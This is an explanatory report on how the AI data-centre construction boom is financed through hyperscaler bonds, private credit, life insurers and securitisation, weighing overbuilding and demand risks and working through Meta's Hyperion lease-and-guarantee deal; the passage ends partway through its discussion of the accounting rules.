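# Debt-financed AI data centres, life insurers and private credit: could overbuilding cause a financial crisis?

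## What is being built, and who is lending the money?

An AI data centre is a large building, or group of buildings, full of specialised chips that train AI models and run them for customers. The biggest technology companies have roughly tripled their capital spending since 2024, largely to build these data centres. Until then they paid for most of their capital spending from their own earnings, but now they borrow, as do the developers who build for them. Some of the lenders are life insurers, which invest people's retirement savings.

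That last link is why central banks now worry about a construction boom. If the companies build more than customers will pay for, the loss may fall on people who have never heard of the data centres. In the autumn of 2026, the US Federal Reserve asked 23 contacts at banks, funds and advisory firms what could endanger the financial system. AI came up in 87% of the answers, up from half in May, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*.

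### A 200-megawatt campus

Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do thousands of calculations in parallel. Server makers mount them in racks. A rack of ordinary servers in an older data centre might use 5 to 10 kilowatts, while a modern AI rack uses 80 to 120 or more. Air cooling can't remove that much heat, so builders pipe liquid directly to the chips. The site also needs storage, very fast networking between the racks, its own substations and a high-voltage connection to the grid. Many older data centres can't host this equipment, which is why the companies are building new ones.

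The industry measures a data centre by the electricity it can draw. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in the Columbia Business School paper *Financing the AI Buildout*, works through the cost of a 200-megawatt campus. The campus can draw about as much power as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes use, and it holds the equivalent of about 2,000 AI racks.

- The building costs about $11 million per megawatt, so $2.2 billion.
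- Substations, transmission upgrades and the grid connection add about $0.4 billion.
- The computing equipment costs about $5.6 billion. (This assumes that 70% of the capacity, or 140 megawatts, goes to GPU-based training, at $40 million per megawatt.)

About two-thirds of the $8.2 billion total is equipment. In earlier data centres, the building made up a larger share. The change matters to lenders because a building and its power connection can last for decades, while faster chips replace old ones every two or three years.

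The two parts also tend to be financed differently. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that the big technology companies put much of their own cash into the equipment, while outside lenders finance the building and the power supply, often covering 70 to 80% of the cost. On this campus that would mean around $2 billion of debt on $2.6 billion of property. A company can therefore look lightly indebted even when there is heavy debt on the buildings it rents.

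Announced and planned projects could add as much as 200 gigawatts of US capacity to an installed base of about 50 between 2026 and 2032. That is a thousand such campuses, or $8.2 trillion at the same unit cost. No one knows how much of it will be built.

### Why the companies started borrowing

Five companies, usually called hyperscalers, own or rent most data-centre capacity: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the owner of Google), Meta and Oracle. Their capital spending, or capex, is what they pay for long-lived assets such as buildings and servers.

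Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the running tally in Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). That was 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, a Chicago Booth article by the finance scholar Stefan Hepp, puts 2025 spending at approximately $380 billion, including Oracle. The four companies' own guidance for 2026 adds up to $720–740 billion, excluding Oracle.

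The cash coming in has grown too, but more slowly. Operating cash flow is the money a business generates before it pays for new buildings and equipment, and free cash flow is what remains afterwards. By mid-May 2026, analysts expected the five hyperscalers to spend over $690 billion during the year, almost all of their combined operating cash flow (Eufinger and Sakasai, 2026, *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk*). Oracle was on course to spend about twice its operating cash flow.

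By the autumn, the strain was visible in the companies' accounts. Three of the five technology giants covered in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. The table compares those cash flow figures, compiled for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, with the spending guidance that Fitzgerald collected.

| Company | Guidance for 2026 capex | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
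|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |

Figures for a single quarter can be misleading. Alphabet's included a $5.2 billion European Union fine and a build-up of chip inventory, and Microsoft spent about $5 billion less than planned because some outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Amazon's decline is harder to attribute to temporary factors, because its free cash flow went from plus $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September.

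Revenue at the three big cloud divisions grew over the year by 39% (Amazon), 48% (Microsoft) and 103% (Google), so the companies' existing businesses are not failing. But a company pays for a data centre while it builds and equips it, then earns the money back over years of selling computing. Income from older sites would pay for new ones if spending held steady, but it can't when spending triples in two years.

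The hyperscalers are also building for customers who could not easily borrow on this scale themselves. In March 2026 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, the two best-known independent AI developers, had a public credit rating. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that by renting from a hyperscaler, they in effect benefit from its creditworthiness.

Forecasters expect the gap to last a few years. The rating agency S&P projects negative free operating cash flow for six big spenders in 2026 and 2027, and a recovery only by 2029. Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, expects the low point in 2027, at about minus $200 billion. Brill runs bond portfolios at the fund manager Invesco that may hold these companies' debt, so he has an interest in the outcome, but his figures are useful. Hyperscaler debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation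 and amortisation have risen by $323 billion. That is a light debt load by ordinary standards, but this measure of earnings does not deduct capital spending, which is where the cash is going.

Hyperscalers turned to the bond market suddenly. Eufinger and Sakasai count $20 billion of hyperscaler bonds sold in 2024 and $109 billion in 2025, about $90 billion of it in the last four months. In the first four and a half months of 2026, the companies sold another $152 billion. By late November that year, according to Brill, Amazon had raised about $99 billion, Alphabet about $80 billion, and Meta and Oracle $25 billion each. Microsoft had sold no bonds.

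Other published totals are much larger, mostly because they define the debt differently. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives $228–296 billion for the five hyperscalers' bonds, about $368 billion for all highly rated AI-related bonds, and $570–680 billion for broader measures that include riskier borrowers. The Federal Reserve's count is at the top of that range, with more than $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Even that count omits one large class of private placements, so nobody has a complete figure.

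### The lenders

Bondholders are the largest measurable group of lenders. A bond is a tradable loan, and the buyers are mainly bond funds, pension funds and insurers. Hyperscaler bonds are investment grade, meaning that a rating agency scores them BBB- or better and considers default relatively unlikely. They are also unsecured, so holders have a claim on the whole company but no particular building as collateral. Chicago Booth estimates that about $520 billion of these bonds are outstanding. Demand has been strong so far. When Meta offered $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, investors ordered $125 billion. But the market is becoming less diversified, since advanced computing now accounts for about 31% of new investment-grade borrowing by non-financial US companies, up from less than 6% in 2023.

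Banks lend mostly to projects. A developer typically sets up a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that owns one project and borrows against it, so that the debt is not the developer's own. The bank lends to the vehicle against the building and the tenant's rent, usually with first claim on the money if something goes wrong. Chicago Booth estimates that project and data-centre loans of this kind, from banks and others, total roughly $250 billion. The Federal Reserve's figure for the largest US banks is close to $1 trillion, but it also covers their exposure to big technology firms, electricity utilities and private credit vehicles. The private credit exposure means that banks also lend to some of the other lenders.

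Private credit consists of loans and bonds that a fund arranges directly with the borrower and that do not trade on public markets. The funds raise their money from pension plans, university endowments, insurers and, increasingly, individuals. They will finance large or unusual deals, such as the $27 billion that Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl raised for the Hyperion campus in Louisiana. Younger borrowers also need these funds, including neoclouds, which borrow to buy AI chips and rent out the computing power. CoreWeave is the best known. Neoclouds and similar firms have borrowed about $35 billion against chips and other assets. Chicago Booth estimates AI-related private credit at $200 billion, though Hepp says this is his own estimate of a market in which lenders do not publish their loans.

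Life insurers collect money now and promise to pay it out later, when a customer dies or during their retirement. Much of the business relevant here is annuities, in which a customer hands over savings in return for a later income or a guaranteed rate of interest. Insurers invest the money until it is due, and debt that pays a fixed return for many years suits promises that run just as long. They buy hyperscaler bonds, but the Federal Reserve also lists them among the holders of the riskier slices of data-centre debt, alongside high-yield bond funds and business development companies (funds that lend to smaller firms). Customers are protected by the insurer's surplus, which is its assets minus its liabilities under regulatory accounting. An insurer with $100 billion of assets and $92 billion of liabilities has a surplus of $8 billion, so it could lose 8% of its investments before it ran short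 of money for policyholders.

The last group of lenders buys securitised debt. In a securitisation, a bank or developer pools the rent from several data centres, or the loans on them, and sells investors bonds repaid from the pool. Holders of senior bonds are paid first and accept a lower return than holders of junior bonds, who take the first losses. Chicago Booth counts about $60 billion of these and related infrastructure securities. The buyers are often the same insurers and pension funds that lend in other ways, and an insurer that owns a Meta bond, a stake in a private credit fund and a senior securitised bond may be depending on the same few tenants for all three.

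### How the bill was expected to split

In the best-known forecast, published in 2025, the bank Morgan Stanley expected $2.9 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2028 to meet the hyperscalers' needs, with more than half coming from outside the companies. According to Van Nieuwerburgh's breakdown, about 60% of the total would be equity, meaning the hyperscalers' own cash and money from outside investors who take an ownership stake. The other 40% would be debt: about $800 billion from private credit, $200 billion from corporate bonds and $150 billion from structured finance such as securitisations.

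Events have already overtaken part of this. Hyperscalers were supposed to need about $200 billion of corporate debt over four years, and they added $365 billion in less than two. The $2.9 trillion total looks low as well. Hyperscaler capex in 2025 and 2026 comes to about $1.1 trillion, and 王 reports an industry expectation of $1.3 trillion for 2027. (Some of that will go on things other than data centres, but outside developers' spending is extra.)

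It is less clear whether private credit will supply most of the debt. Hepp estimates that $520 billion of bonds are outstanding, against $200 billion of private credit. His figures aren't fully comparable with Morgan Stanley's, because they cover existing debt of any age and some of what he classes as project finance could count as private credit elsewhere. Through 2026, at least, the public bond market has supplied more of the debt than Morgan Stanley expected.

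### From the user to the annuity holder

Suppose an engineering firm pays a monthly subscription for an AI assistant. The lab that makes the assistant spends much of its income on computing. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes how several labs own no large data centres and rent from cloud companies, either by the GPU-hour or under contracts with a minimum yearly spend. The cloud company, perhaps a hyperscaler, pays rent to the special purpose vehicle that owns the building, and the vehicle uses the rent to pay interest on its debt. One of its lenders is a life insurer, which uses the interest to pay a retired teacher the rate it guaranteed on her annuity. The insurer had lent her savings to the vehicle, which used them to pay the building contractors.

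If the engineering firm and thousands of others cancel, the teacher does not lose money immediately, because the lab still owes its minimum payments and the hyperscaler still owes rent until its lease ends, even if the chips sit idle. If the rent does stop, the vehicle's owners lose their stake before its lenders lose anything, and the insurer's surplus then absorbs losses before the teacher does. Contagion, the spread of losses or withdrawals to firms that never made the bad loans, could work faster. Customers of another insurer with no data-centre debt might read about the first insurer and ask for their money back.

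## Is capacity being built faster than demand will fill it?

The interest on a data-centre loan depends on somebody wanting the computing power. Critics who call the industry overbuilt can mean any of these:

- Data centres stand empty today.
- Data centres will stand empty in a few years, when the ones now under construction open.
- Data centres will be busy, but at rents too low to repay what they cost.

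There is little sign of empty data centres today. Whether they empty later depends on how much of the planned construction goes ahead and whether a few AI companies keep growing. Low rents look like the most likely problem, because they could occur even while demand is booming.

### Why today's data centres look full

The best evidence would be utilisation, the share of installed chips doing paid work, but the big cloud companies don't routinely publish it. The next best is what buyers pay for computing at short notice. Owners with spare capacity rent it out cheaply, as hotels do with unsold rooms. Anthropic found the opposite in the third quarter of 2026. It said in its share prospectus that computing bought under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year deals, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped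 in the third quarter*. The short-term agreements came to $5 billion and helped turn a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million.

That is one buyer's bill, and a company growing as fast as Anthropic may have ordered too little in advance. But other evidence also points to a shortage. The big cloud divisions are still growing fast, and Microsoft's outside suppliers have been delivering capacity late. Microsoft's commitments to lease buildings it does not yet occupy rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). Microsoft would have little reason to double these commitments if the data centres it already has were sitting empty.

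Sites with a large grid connection and permits already in place are scarce, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study of Anthropic's building programme. This scarcity helps keep existing data centres full and their rents high, but lenders can't rely on it for the length of a 20-year loan because it eases as new connections arrive.

### How much of the plan will open?

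US developers may add 200 gigawatts of capacity by 2032, about four times what is installed today. Cost alone might not prevent this, because at the 200-megawatt campus's cost per megawatt they would need about $1.2 trillion a year, less than the $1.3 trillion the industry expects the hyperscalers to spend worldwide in 2027.

Electricity forecasts are much harder to square with the plan. The International Energy Agency expects data centres worldwide to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, according to Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*. Running at 60% of full power, 200 gigawatts would use about 1,050 terawatt-hours a year. So the new American data centres alone would use more than the agency expects from every data centre in the world. (The plans run two years past the forecast, but two years of growth wouldn't close a gap this large.)

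Either the agency's estimate is far too low or much of the 200 gigawatts will never open. The second seems more likely, because announcing a project costs a developer little. The 200-gigawatt figure is therefore weak evidence of a coming glut. Lenders face more risk from the smaller number of projects that are built and then lose their intended customer.

### The customers' revenue

Many of the new data centres depend on two customers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Wachter and Wachter, for example, base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 spending partly on OpenAI's promise to use 2 gigawatts of Amazon's own AI chips and Anthropic's promise to use 5.

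Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Almost no company of its size has ever grown that fast, but the growth is slowing. Revenue rose from the previous quarter by 144% (about $6.9 billion) in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% ($5.4 billion) in the third.

OpenAI's revenue growth has stalled, at least for now. Its annualised revenue, which extends a recent period's sales to a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal expectations, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. Revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters, as Landymore (2026) notes in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately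 Needs Growth*. These figures come from leaks, and OpenAI won't say how it calculates them.

Two flat months don't show that people want less AI. Customers disliked OpenAI's newest model and could use products from Anthropic, Google or Amazon instead. Customers who switch still need data centres, but perhaps different ones. Strong demand at Anthropic may therefore do little to help an insurer that lent against a data centre that mainly serves OpenAI.

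Cloud companies often answer doubts about demand by pointing to their order backlogs, the contracts that customers have signed but not yet used. Anthropic shows how much a backlog depends on the customer. By the end of September it had promised to spend about $895 billion on computing and infrastructure, with the last payments due by 2045. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) gives the timing:

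- $69.8 billion falls due by the end of September 2027. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, extended to a full year, is $68 billion.
- Another $377.7 billion falls due between then and the end of 2030, an average of $116 billion a year.

Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic a little over half of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. To keep the share at about half, it would need around $230 billion a year in revenue by the end of the decade, more than three times the current rate. Two more quarters of 47% growth would more than double its revenue, so the target is not absurd. But the suppliers' backlog shows only that Anthropic expects the demand to exist, and the company told investors in the same prospectus that it could not assure them of any further growth.

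Both companies can keep paying for a while without growing. Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit in September, before it sold shares to the public. OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to one of Forlini's sources, and expects to burn $45 billion this year. At that rate OpenAI's money would last almost three years. Both companies are therefore unlikely to default in the next few months, but the loans on many of the buildings run far longer than three years.

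### Who trusted Anthropic with $50 billion?

Investors would presumably stop lending if they thought demand was about to disappear. Epoch AI examined their willingness to lend for Anthropic's plan, announced in November 2025, to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Anthropic then had less than $9 billion of annualised revenue. Epoch traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

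A special purpose vehicle borrows about $34.5 billion to buy racks holding more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips (TPUs). It leases the racks to Anthropic for five years and repays the lenders from the lease payments. Broadcom, a supplier that benefits from the deployment, backs $30 billion of the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and it then covers any remaining shortfall on the debt it backs, up to a reported $29 billion.

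The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of computing capacity. The tenant is Fluidstack, a cloud company that supplies Anthropic, and Google has agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

Interest rates give some idea of how risky lenders thought the debt was. Most of the chip debt protected by Broadcom pays 5.75%. The last $4.5 billion, which lacks that protection and is repaid after the rest, pays 8.5%. At Lake Mariner, one of the data centres in New York, lenders wanted 7.75% even with Google's support.

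Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on building. The lenders' bet has gone well so far, as Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026. But investors were exposed to Anthropic without protection on only 13% of the chip debt. For the rest, they relied heavily on Broadcom, which profits when Anthropic installs more chips. The study is therefore better evidence that financing is available than that demand will last. If companies are overbuilding, readily available financing lets them continue for longer.

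### Gartner's $4.9 trillion gap

The most widely quoted estimate of overbuilding comes from the research firm Gartner (2026). In October it calculated that owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion of cumulative revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return on the money invested. Gartner expects no more than $3.6 trillion, a shortfall of at least $4.9 trillion.

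Gartner forecasts capital spending of $7.5 trillion from 2025 through 2030. It also predicts that companies owning significant infrastructure will earn less than half of all AI revenue, since many sellers of AI products own almost none. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) gives a tighter limit, predicting that at most 30% of revenue from AI software, services and consumer products will count towards the cost of the infrastructure. Hong puts revenue from all three at $4.4 trillion by 2030, presumably per year, because 30% of a cumulative $4.4 trillion would be only $1.3 trillion.

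The claimed gap mainly concerns low returns. In Gartner's forecast, customers use the data centres, but too little of what they pay reaches the owners. More than $3.5 trillion of spending could then be exposed to write-downs by 2030, where companies record in their accounts that assets are worth less than they paid.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed 30% share. Anthropic spends a little over half of its revenue on computing and infrastructure. If the whole industry passed on 50%, the owners' revenue would be $6 trillion and the gap would shrink by half, to $2.5 trillion. Anthropic is probably not typical, because it trains its own models. A firm that sells accounting software with an AI feature will spend much less of its income on computing.

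Gartner's test is too harsh if it counts the full $7.5 trillion against revenue earned by 2030, because a building finished in 2029 can earn rent for decades. Gartner says a 12% return could come at the end of 2032 at the earliest. That suggests a long wait for some investors rather than a permanent loss of $4.9 trillion, although a borrower with debts due in 2029 may fail before then.

The consultancy Bain reached a similar conclusion. Cooter (2026), in *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030*, reports Bain's estimate that yearly spending on AI infrastructure could reach $1.5 trillion by 2031, and that AI services would need to bring in more than $6 trillion a year to pay for it. At their current rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together bring in about $118 billion a year. They are only part of the market, and some companies benefit from AI through better advertising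 or cheaper operations instead of AI sales. Still, the industry would have to grow enormously to approach $6 trillion.

Demand for computing has been growing faster than Gartner expected. In November, Gartner forecast that worldwide spending on AI infrastructure would reach $2.4 trillion in 2027, up 53% from the year before, partly because of faster growth in inference (running finished models for users). This total appears to cover more than the October one, so the two shouldn't be added together. Even if data centres are busier than forecast, they can still fail to repay their cost if the price of computing falls quickly enough.

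### Can cheaper AI mean more spending?

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This needn't hurt those who own the computers, because people use more of something when it gets cheaper.

Suppose customers buy 100 million units of AI work at $1 each, and then the price halves. If they buy 300 million units at the new price, their spending rises from $100 million to $150 million. If they buy only 150 million, it falls to $75 million. Usage rises in both cases, so booming usage alone can't show that data centres will earn back their cost.

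Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage rise in usage for each 1% fall in price. As prices fall, total spending rises if elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. At a constant elasticity of e, cutting the price to one-thirteenth multiplies usage by 13^e and spending by 13^(e − 1).

| Elasticity | Usage after a 13-fold price cut | Total spending |
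|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 22 times as high | up 67% |
| 1.0 | 13 times as high | unchanged |
| 0.8 | 8 times as high | down 40% |

Nobody knows which row describes AI. Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue to price cuts and discounts between the second and third quarters, yet its total revenue rose by $5.4 billion because customers used more. That fits an elasticity well above 1. But the company was also releasing better models and winning new customers, and either would have raised usage even without the price cuts.

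The example also exaggerates the effect on real bills. Epoch's figure is for a fixed level of performance, but many customers move to the newest model and give it harder work.

How cheaper AI affects a data centre's owner depends on whether the savings come from better software or better chips. Better software also lets old chips do more work, so they may keep their value if demand is elastic. Better chips mostly help whoever buys them, and an owner with three-year-old equipment then has to match the rents of a competitor whose machines do the same work for less.

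### What if the chips last four years?

The campus from the previous section cost $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion was computing equipment and $2.6 billion was the building and its power supply. How much it has to earn each year depends on how long the equipment stays useful and on the cost of capital, the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require.

The level yearly payment that recovers a cost C over n years, at a cost of capital r, is C × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n). A mortgage payment works the same way. At Gartner's 12%, and assuming that the building lasts 25 years:

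- The building and power supply need $0.33 billion a year.
- The equipment needs $1.23 billion a year if it lasts seven years, for a total of $1.56 billion.
- The equipment needs $1.84 billion a year if it lasts four years, for a total of $2.18 billion.

The shorter life therefore raises the annual bill by about $0.6 billion, or 40%. The bill excludes running costs. Electricity at full power would add about $0.1 billion a year at $60 per megawatt-hour, and staff and repairs would add more. Cheaper capital lowers the bill but doesn't remove the difference. At a 6% cost of capital, the campus needs $1.21 billion a year with seven-year equipment and $1.82 billion with four-year equipment.

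The problem may not show in a company's accounts for a time. Companies deduct the cost of equipment from profit over its expected life, which is called depreciation. Spread equally, a $5.6 billion cost is $0.8 billion a year over seven years or $1.4 billion over four. A company that assumes seven years when the equipment lasts four will overstate its profit by $0.6 billion a year until it writes the equipment down.

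Assuming level payments is generous to the owner, since rents on ageing chips usually fall. Suppose the rent for the equipment drops by 30% a year and the cost of capital is 12%. The campus must then earn about $3.1 billion in its first year if the chips last four years, and $2.8 billion if they last seven. The three extra years are worth very little to a lender, even if the chips still run perfectly, because by the seventh year the equipment earns only 12% of its original rent.

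A long lease at a fixed rent protects the owner from all this. The lease in Anthropic's TPU deal lasts five years, so the lenders don't have to bet on what seven-year-old chips will earn. The danger is greatest for owners who rent out their chips by the hour or on short contracts. According to the version of Gartner's forecast in *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (Gibson, 2026), spending on rented AI computing will grow from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030. Gartner expects that to be too slow for most providers to recover their costs before the next generation of chips replaces the current one. It predicts that more than 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030.

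### What the companies must believe

Companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars presumably expect to earn it back. Wachter and Wachter use this assumption to work out how good AI would have to become for the spending to pay off.

The analysis starts with the spending of the five hyperscalers, which rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025 and was expected to reach $755 billion in 2026 and $1,090 billion in 2027. It then assumes that the expected future earnings on the last dollar invested, discounted for time and risk, just equal its cost (a net present value of zero), and examines what would make that much investment worthwhile.

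In the model, other things being equal, the amount of capital a company wants is proportional to its productivity, meaning how much it can produce with given resources. The return that companies privately require, which nobody can observe, also affects how much capital they want, but by the same proportion before and after productivity jumps. The size of the jump can therefore be estimated without knowing that return. Spending has to rise by more than productivity for a while, because companies must build the extra capital as well as replace what wears out. On these assumptions, the sevenfold rise in spending from 2022 to 2027 implies that productivity in the AI sector becomes about 2.7 times as high.

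That single jump would add about 5 percentage points to the growth of the US economy by 2030. Further jumps could raise this to as much as 58 points. Even the lowest figure is far above some other economists' estimates. For example, Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.7 percentage points to productivity over ten years. The hyperscalers have expanded their plans since Wachter and Wachter wrote, so the implied jump is now probably larger.

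This argument shows how much has to go well for the companies' investments to pay off, but not that they will. It is close to circular as evidence against overbuilding, because it assumes from the start that the companies invest sensibly. A company that builds because it fears being left behind by its rivals would produce the same spending figures.

### Valuations that are both justified and fragile

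People often ask whether AI is a bubble, as if high share prices must be either sensible or foolish. The MIT economist Ricardo Caballero thinks they can be sensible and still collapse. In the model of Caballero (2026), in *Speculative-Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, the same economy can settle in either of two stable states, one with little capital and no AI and the other with a lot of both. It can move from the first to the second as follows:

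1. Investors become optimistic about AI.
2. The market value of capital rises above what it costs to build.
3. Building becomes profitable, so companies invest heavily.
4. AI starts to do work that people did before, and income moves from workers to the owners of capital. Returns hold up, because AI adds to the supply of labour as well as the stock of machines.
5. The owners save more of their income than workers do, and the extra saving eventually pushes interest rates down.
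6. Lower interest rates make future profits worth more today, which justifies the optimism that started the process.

No one in this account is making a mistake, but the high prices last only while investors expect each other to stay confident. If they lose confidence, prices fall and companies stop building. The shift in income and saving then doesn't happen, interest rates don't fall, and the lower prices are justified too. *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) puts the loss in AI suppliers' market value between June and mid-November at $4.2 trillion, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether such a reversal has begun.

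The mechanism is plausible, though the saving effect in steps 4 to 6 is a lot to expect in the next few years, and Caballero expects rates to stay high early in the boom. The model also leaves out explicit risk, so it can't be used to identify which lenders would lose money in a crash. Its most useful result for lenders is that the high-capital state can disappear if chips become obsolete faster, because they then have to earn more each year to be worth owning. Higher borrowing costs can have the same effect, while more productive AI can make the high-capital state the only possible outcome. Rapid progress in AI therefore supports the boom by making computing more valuable, but also threatens it by making existing chips obsolete sooner.

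The answer also differs between companies. Wang and Chen find strong support for the valuations of the largest public infrastructure firms, but they see bubble-like behaviour among speculative data-centre projects, highly valued private AI developers and AI applications that earn thin profits. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, had revenue of $81.6 billion in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year. It keeps the money from a chip it has sold even if the chip is never used. The buyer and its lenders have to recover that money over the following years.

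## How do technology companies finance data centres off their balance sheets?

A technology company that borrows to build a data centre has to show the debt on its balance sheet, the statement of what it owns and owes. If it rents from a special purpose vehicle instead, it gets the same data centre and pays for it over much the same period, but the vehicle legally owes most of the debt.

The best-known example is Hyperion, the campus that Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana. More of its terms are public than is usual for a private deal, so we can estimate how much of the risk Meta has passed on.

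### How the Hyperion deal works

Meta began construction in December 2024 as the only owner. In October 2025 it brought in funds managed by Blue Owl, and the deal now works like this:

1. Meta put the land and the unfinished buildings into a joint venture. The Blue Owl funds put in about $7 billion of cash, some of it borrowed, and took 80% of the venture. Meta kept 20% and received about $3 billion in cash, as Meta (2025) announced at the time.
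2. Beignet, a special purpose vehicle, borrowed $27.3 billion by selling bonds that pay 6.58% interest. It repays them in instalments until 2049. The fund manager Pimco bought nearly $18 billion of them.
3. The money pays for about 2 gigawatts of buildings, power supply and cooling, but not for the chips. Meta manages the construction and bears the cost of overruns and delays.
4. From 2029, Meta rents the whole campus on a four-year lease, which it can renew four times. The rent repays the bonds.
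5. At each renewal date, Meta can leave all or part of the campus. The part it leaves then goes up for sale. If the price is below an agreed sum, Meta pays the difference.

The promise in the last step is a residual value guarantee. It covers the first 16 years, which should include all four dates on which Meta could leave before the bonds mature (2033, 2037, 2041 and 2045).

The guarantee settles a conflict between Meta and its lenders. Meta wants short leases because chips change every few years and it may not need this site in 2040, but the lenders want 20 years of reliable income before they lend $27 billion. Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that the guarantee was decisive in starting a bidding war among lenders.

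### How thin is the cushion?

Van Nieuwerburgh puts the project's debt at about 90% of its value. The project has $27.3 billion of bonds and only about $3.1 billion of the owners' money. A fall of about 10% in the campus's value would wipe out the owners' stake, and without a guarantee the lenders would bear any further loss. At the end of 2025, Meta's own debt was 25% of the company's value if its shares are counted at their accounting value, or 4% at their market price.

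Lenders also look at the debt service coverage ratio, which is the cash available to pay them divided by the interest and principal due in the same period. Schmedders reports that a later version of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper, published by the Brookings Institution, puts the ratio at 1.12 for Hyperion.

If Beignet repaid its bonds in equal yearly payments over the 20 years of the leases, it would owe about $2.5 billion a year. At a ratio of 1.12, it would receive 1.12 times that amount, or $2.8 billion, leaving $0.3 billion to spare. It could still make its payments if the cash it received fell by up to about 11% (1 − 1/1.12).

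This margin is less alarming than it would be for a hotel, whose income varies with the season, because Meta owes the same rent whether its chips are busy or idle. Beignet's cash falls only if Meta stops paying or gives up part of the campus. Other data-centre deals have similar margins. A rating release on Business Wire gives an average ratio of 1.14 for another leased project.

That project's lenders don't need the tenant to renew, a protection that Hyperion's lenders lack. Meta's first four-year leases at Hyperion commit it to only $12.3 billion of rent, less than half of what Beignet borrowed, before any interest. The rest has to come from renewals, a sale or the guarantee.

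### What if Meta leaves?

Under the guarantee, Meta owes the guaranteed value minus the sale price, or nothing if the sale price is higher. In its accounts for the first quarter of 2026, Meta puts the guaranteed value at about $28 billion for the whole campus and says it falls over time.

Suppose that Meta leaves the entire campus in 2033. By then the guaranteed value is $25 billion and Beignet still owes its lenders $24 billion. (These figures are invented, as are the sale prices below, and the example ignores the costs of selling.)

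| Sale price | Meta pays | Lenders receive | Left for the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | nothing | $24 billion | $6 billion |
| $25 billion | nothing | $24 billion | $1 billion |
| $15 billion | $10 billion | $24 billion | $1 billion |
| $15 billion, but Meta can't pay | nothing | $15 billion | nothing |

The lenders lose money only in the last row, where they are $9 billion short. This can happen only if the campus loses much of its value and Meta cannot keep its promise.

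These two events are related. Meta is most likely to leave if the price of computing has fallen too far to justify the rent, and the few other companies that could use a 2-gigawatt campus in rural Louisiana would be facing the same slump. The guarantee is therefore most likely to cost Meta a lot of money when it is already doing badly.

Meta would have to do very badly to miss the payment. Its profit in the first quarter of 2026 was $26.8 billion, almost as much as the whole guarantee. Its free cash flow had turned negative by the third quarter, but its advertising business brought in $55 billion in the first quarter, so Meta doesn't depend on selling AI to pay its rent.

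The guarantee also makes Meta less likely to leave. If leaving costs $10 billion and four more years of rent costs around $12 billion, Meta can keep using the campus for about $2 billion more than it would pay to leave.

### Why the debt isn't on Meta's balance sheet

Meta had $58.7 billion of its own bonds outstanding at the end of 2025. Adding Beignet's bonds would have raised that total by almost half. Three accounting rules allow Meta to leave those bonds, and most of its promises to the venture, off its balance sheet.

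Under lease accounting rules, a company includes rent for a renewal period on its balance sheet only when it is "reasonably certain" to renew. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in the slides *Data Centers*, takes this to mean a probability of at least 70%. Meta doesn't treat its renewals as that likely, so it leaves out that rent. Rent under the first leases also stays off the balance sheet until they start in 2029.

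The rule on guarantees is that Meta must record a liability if it will "probably" have to pay, and Meta says this isn't probable.

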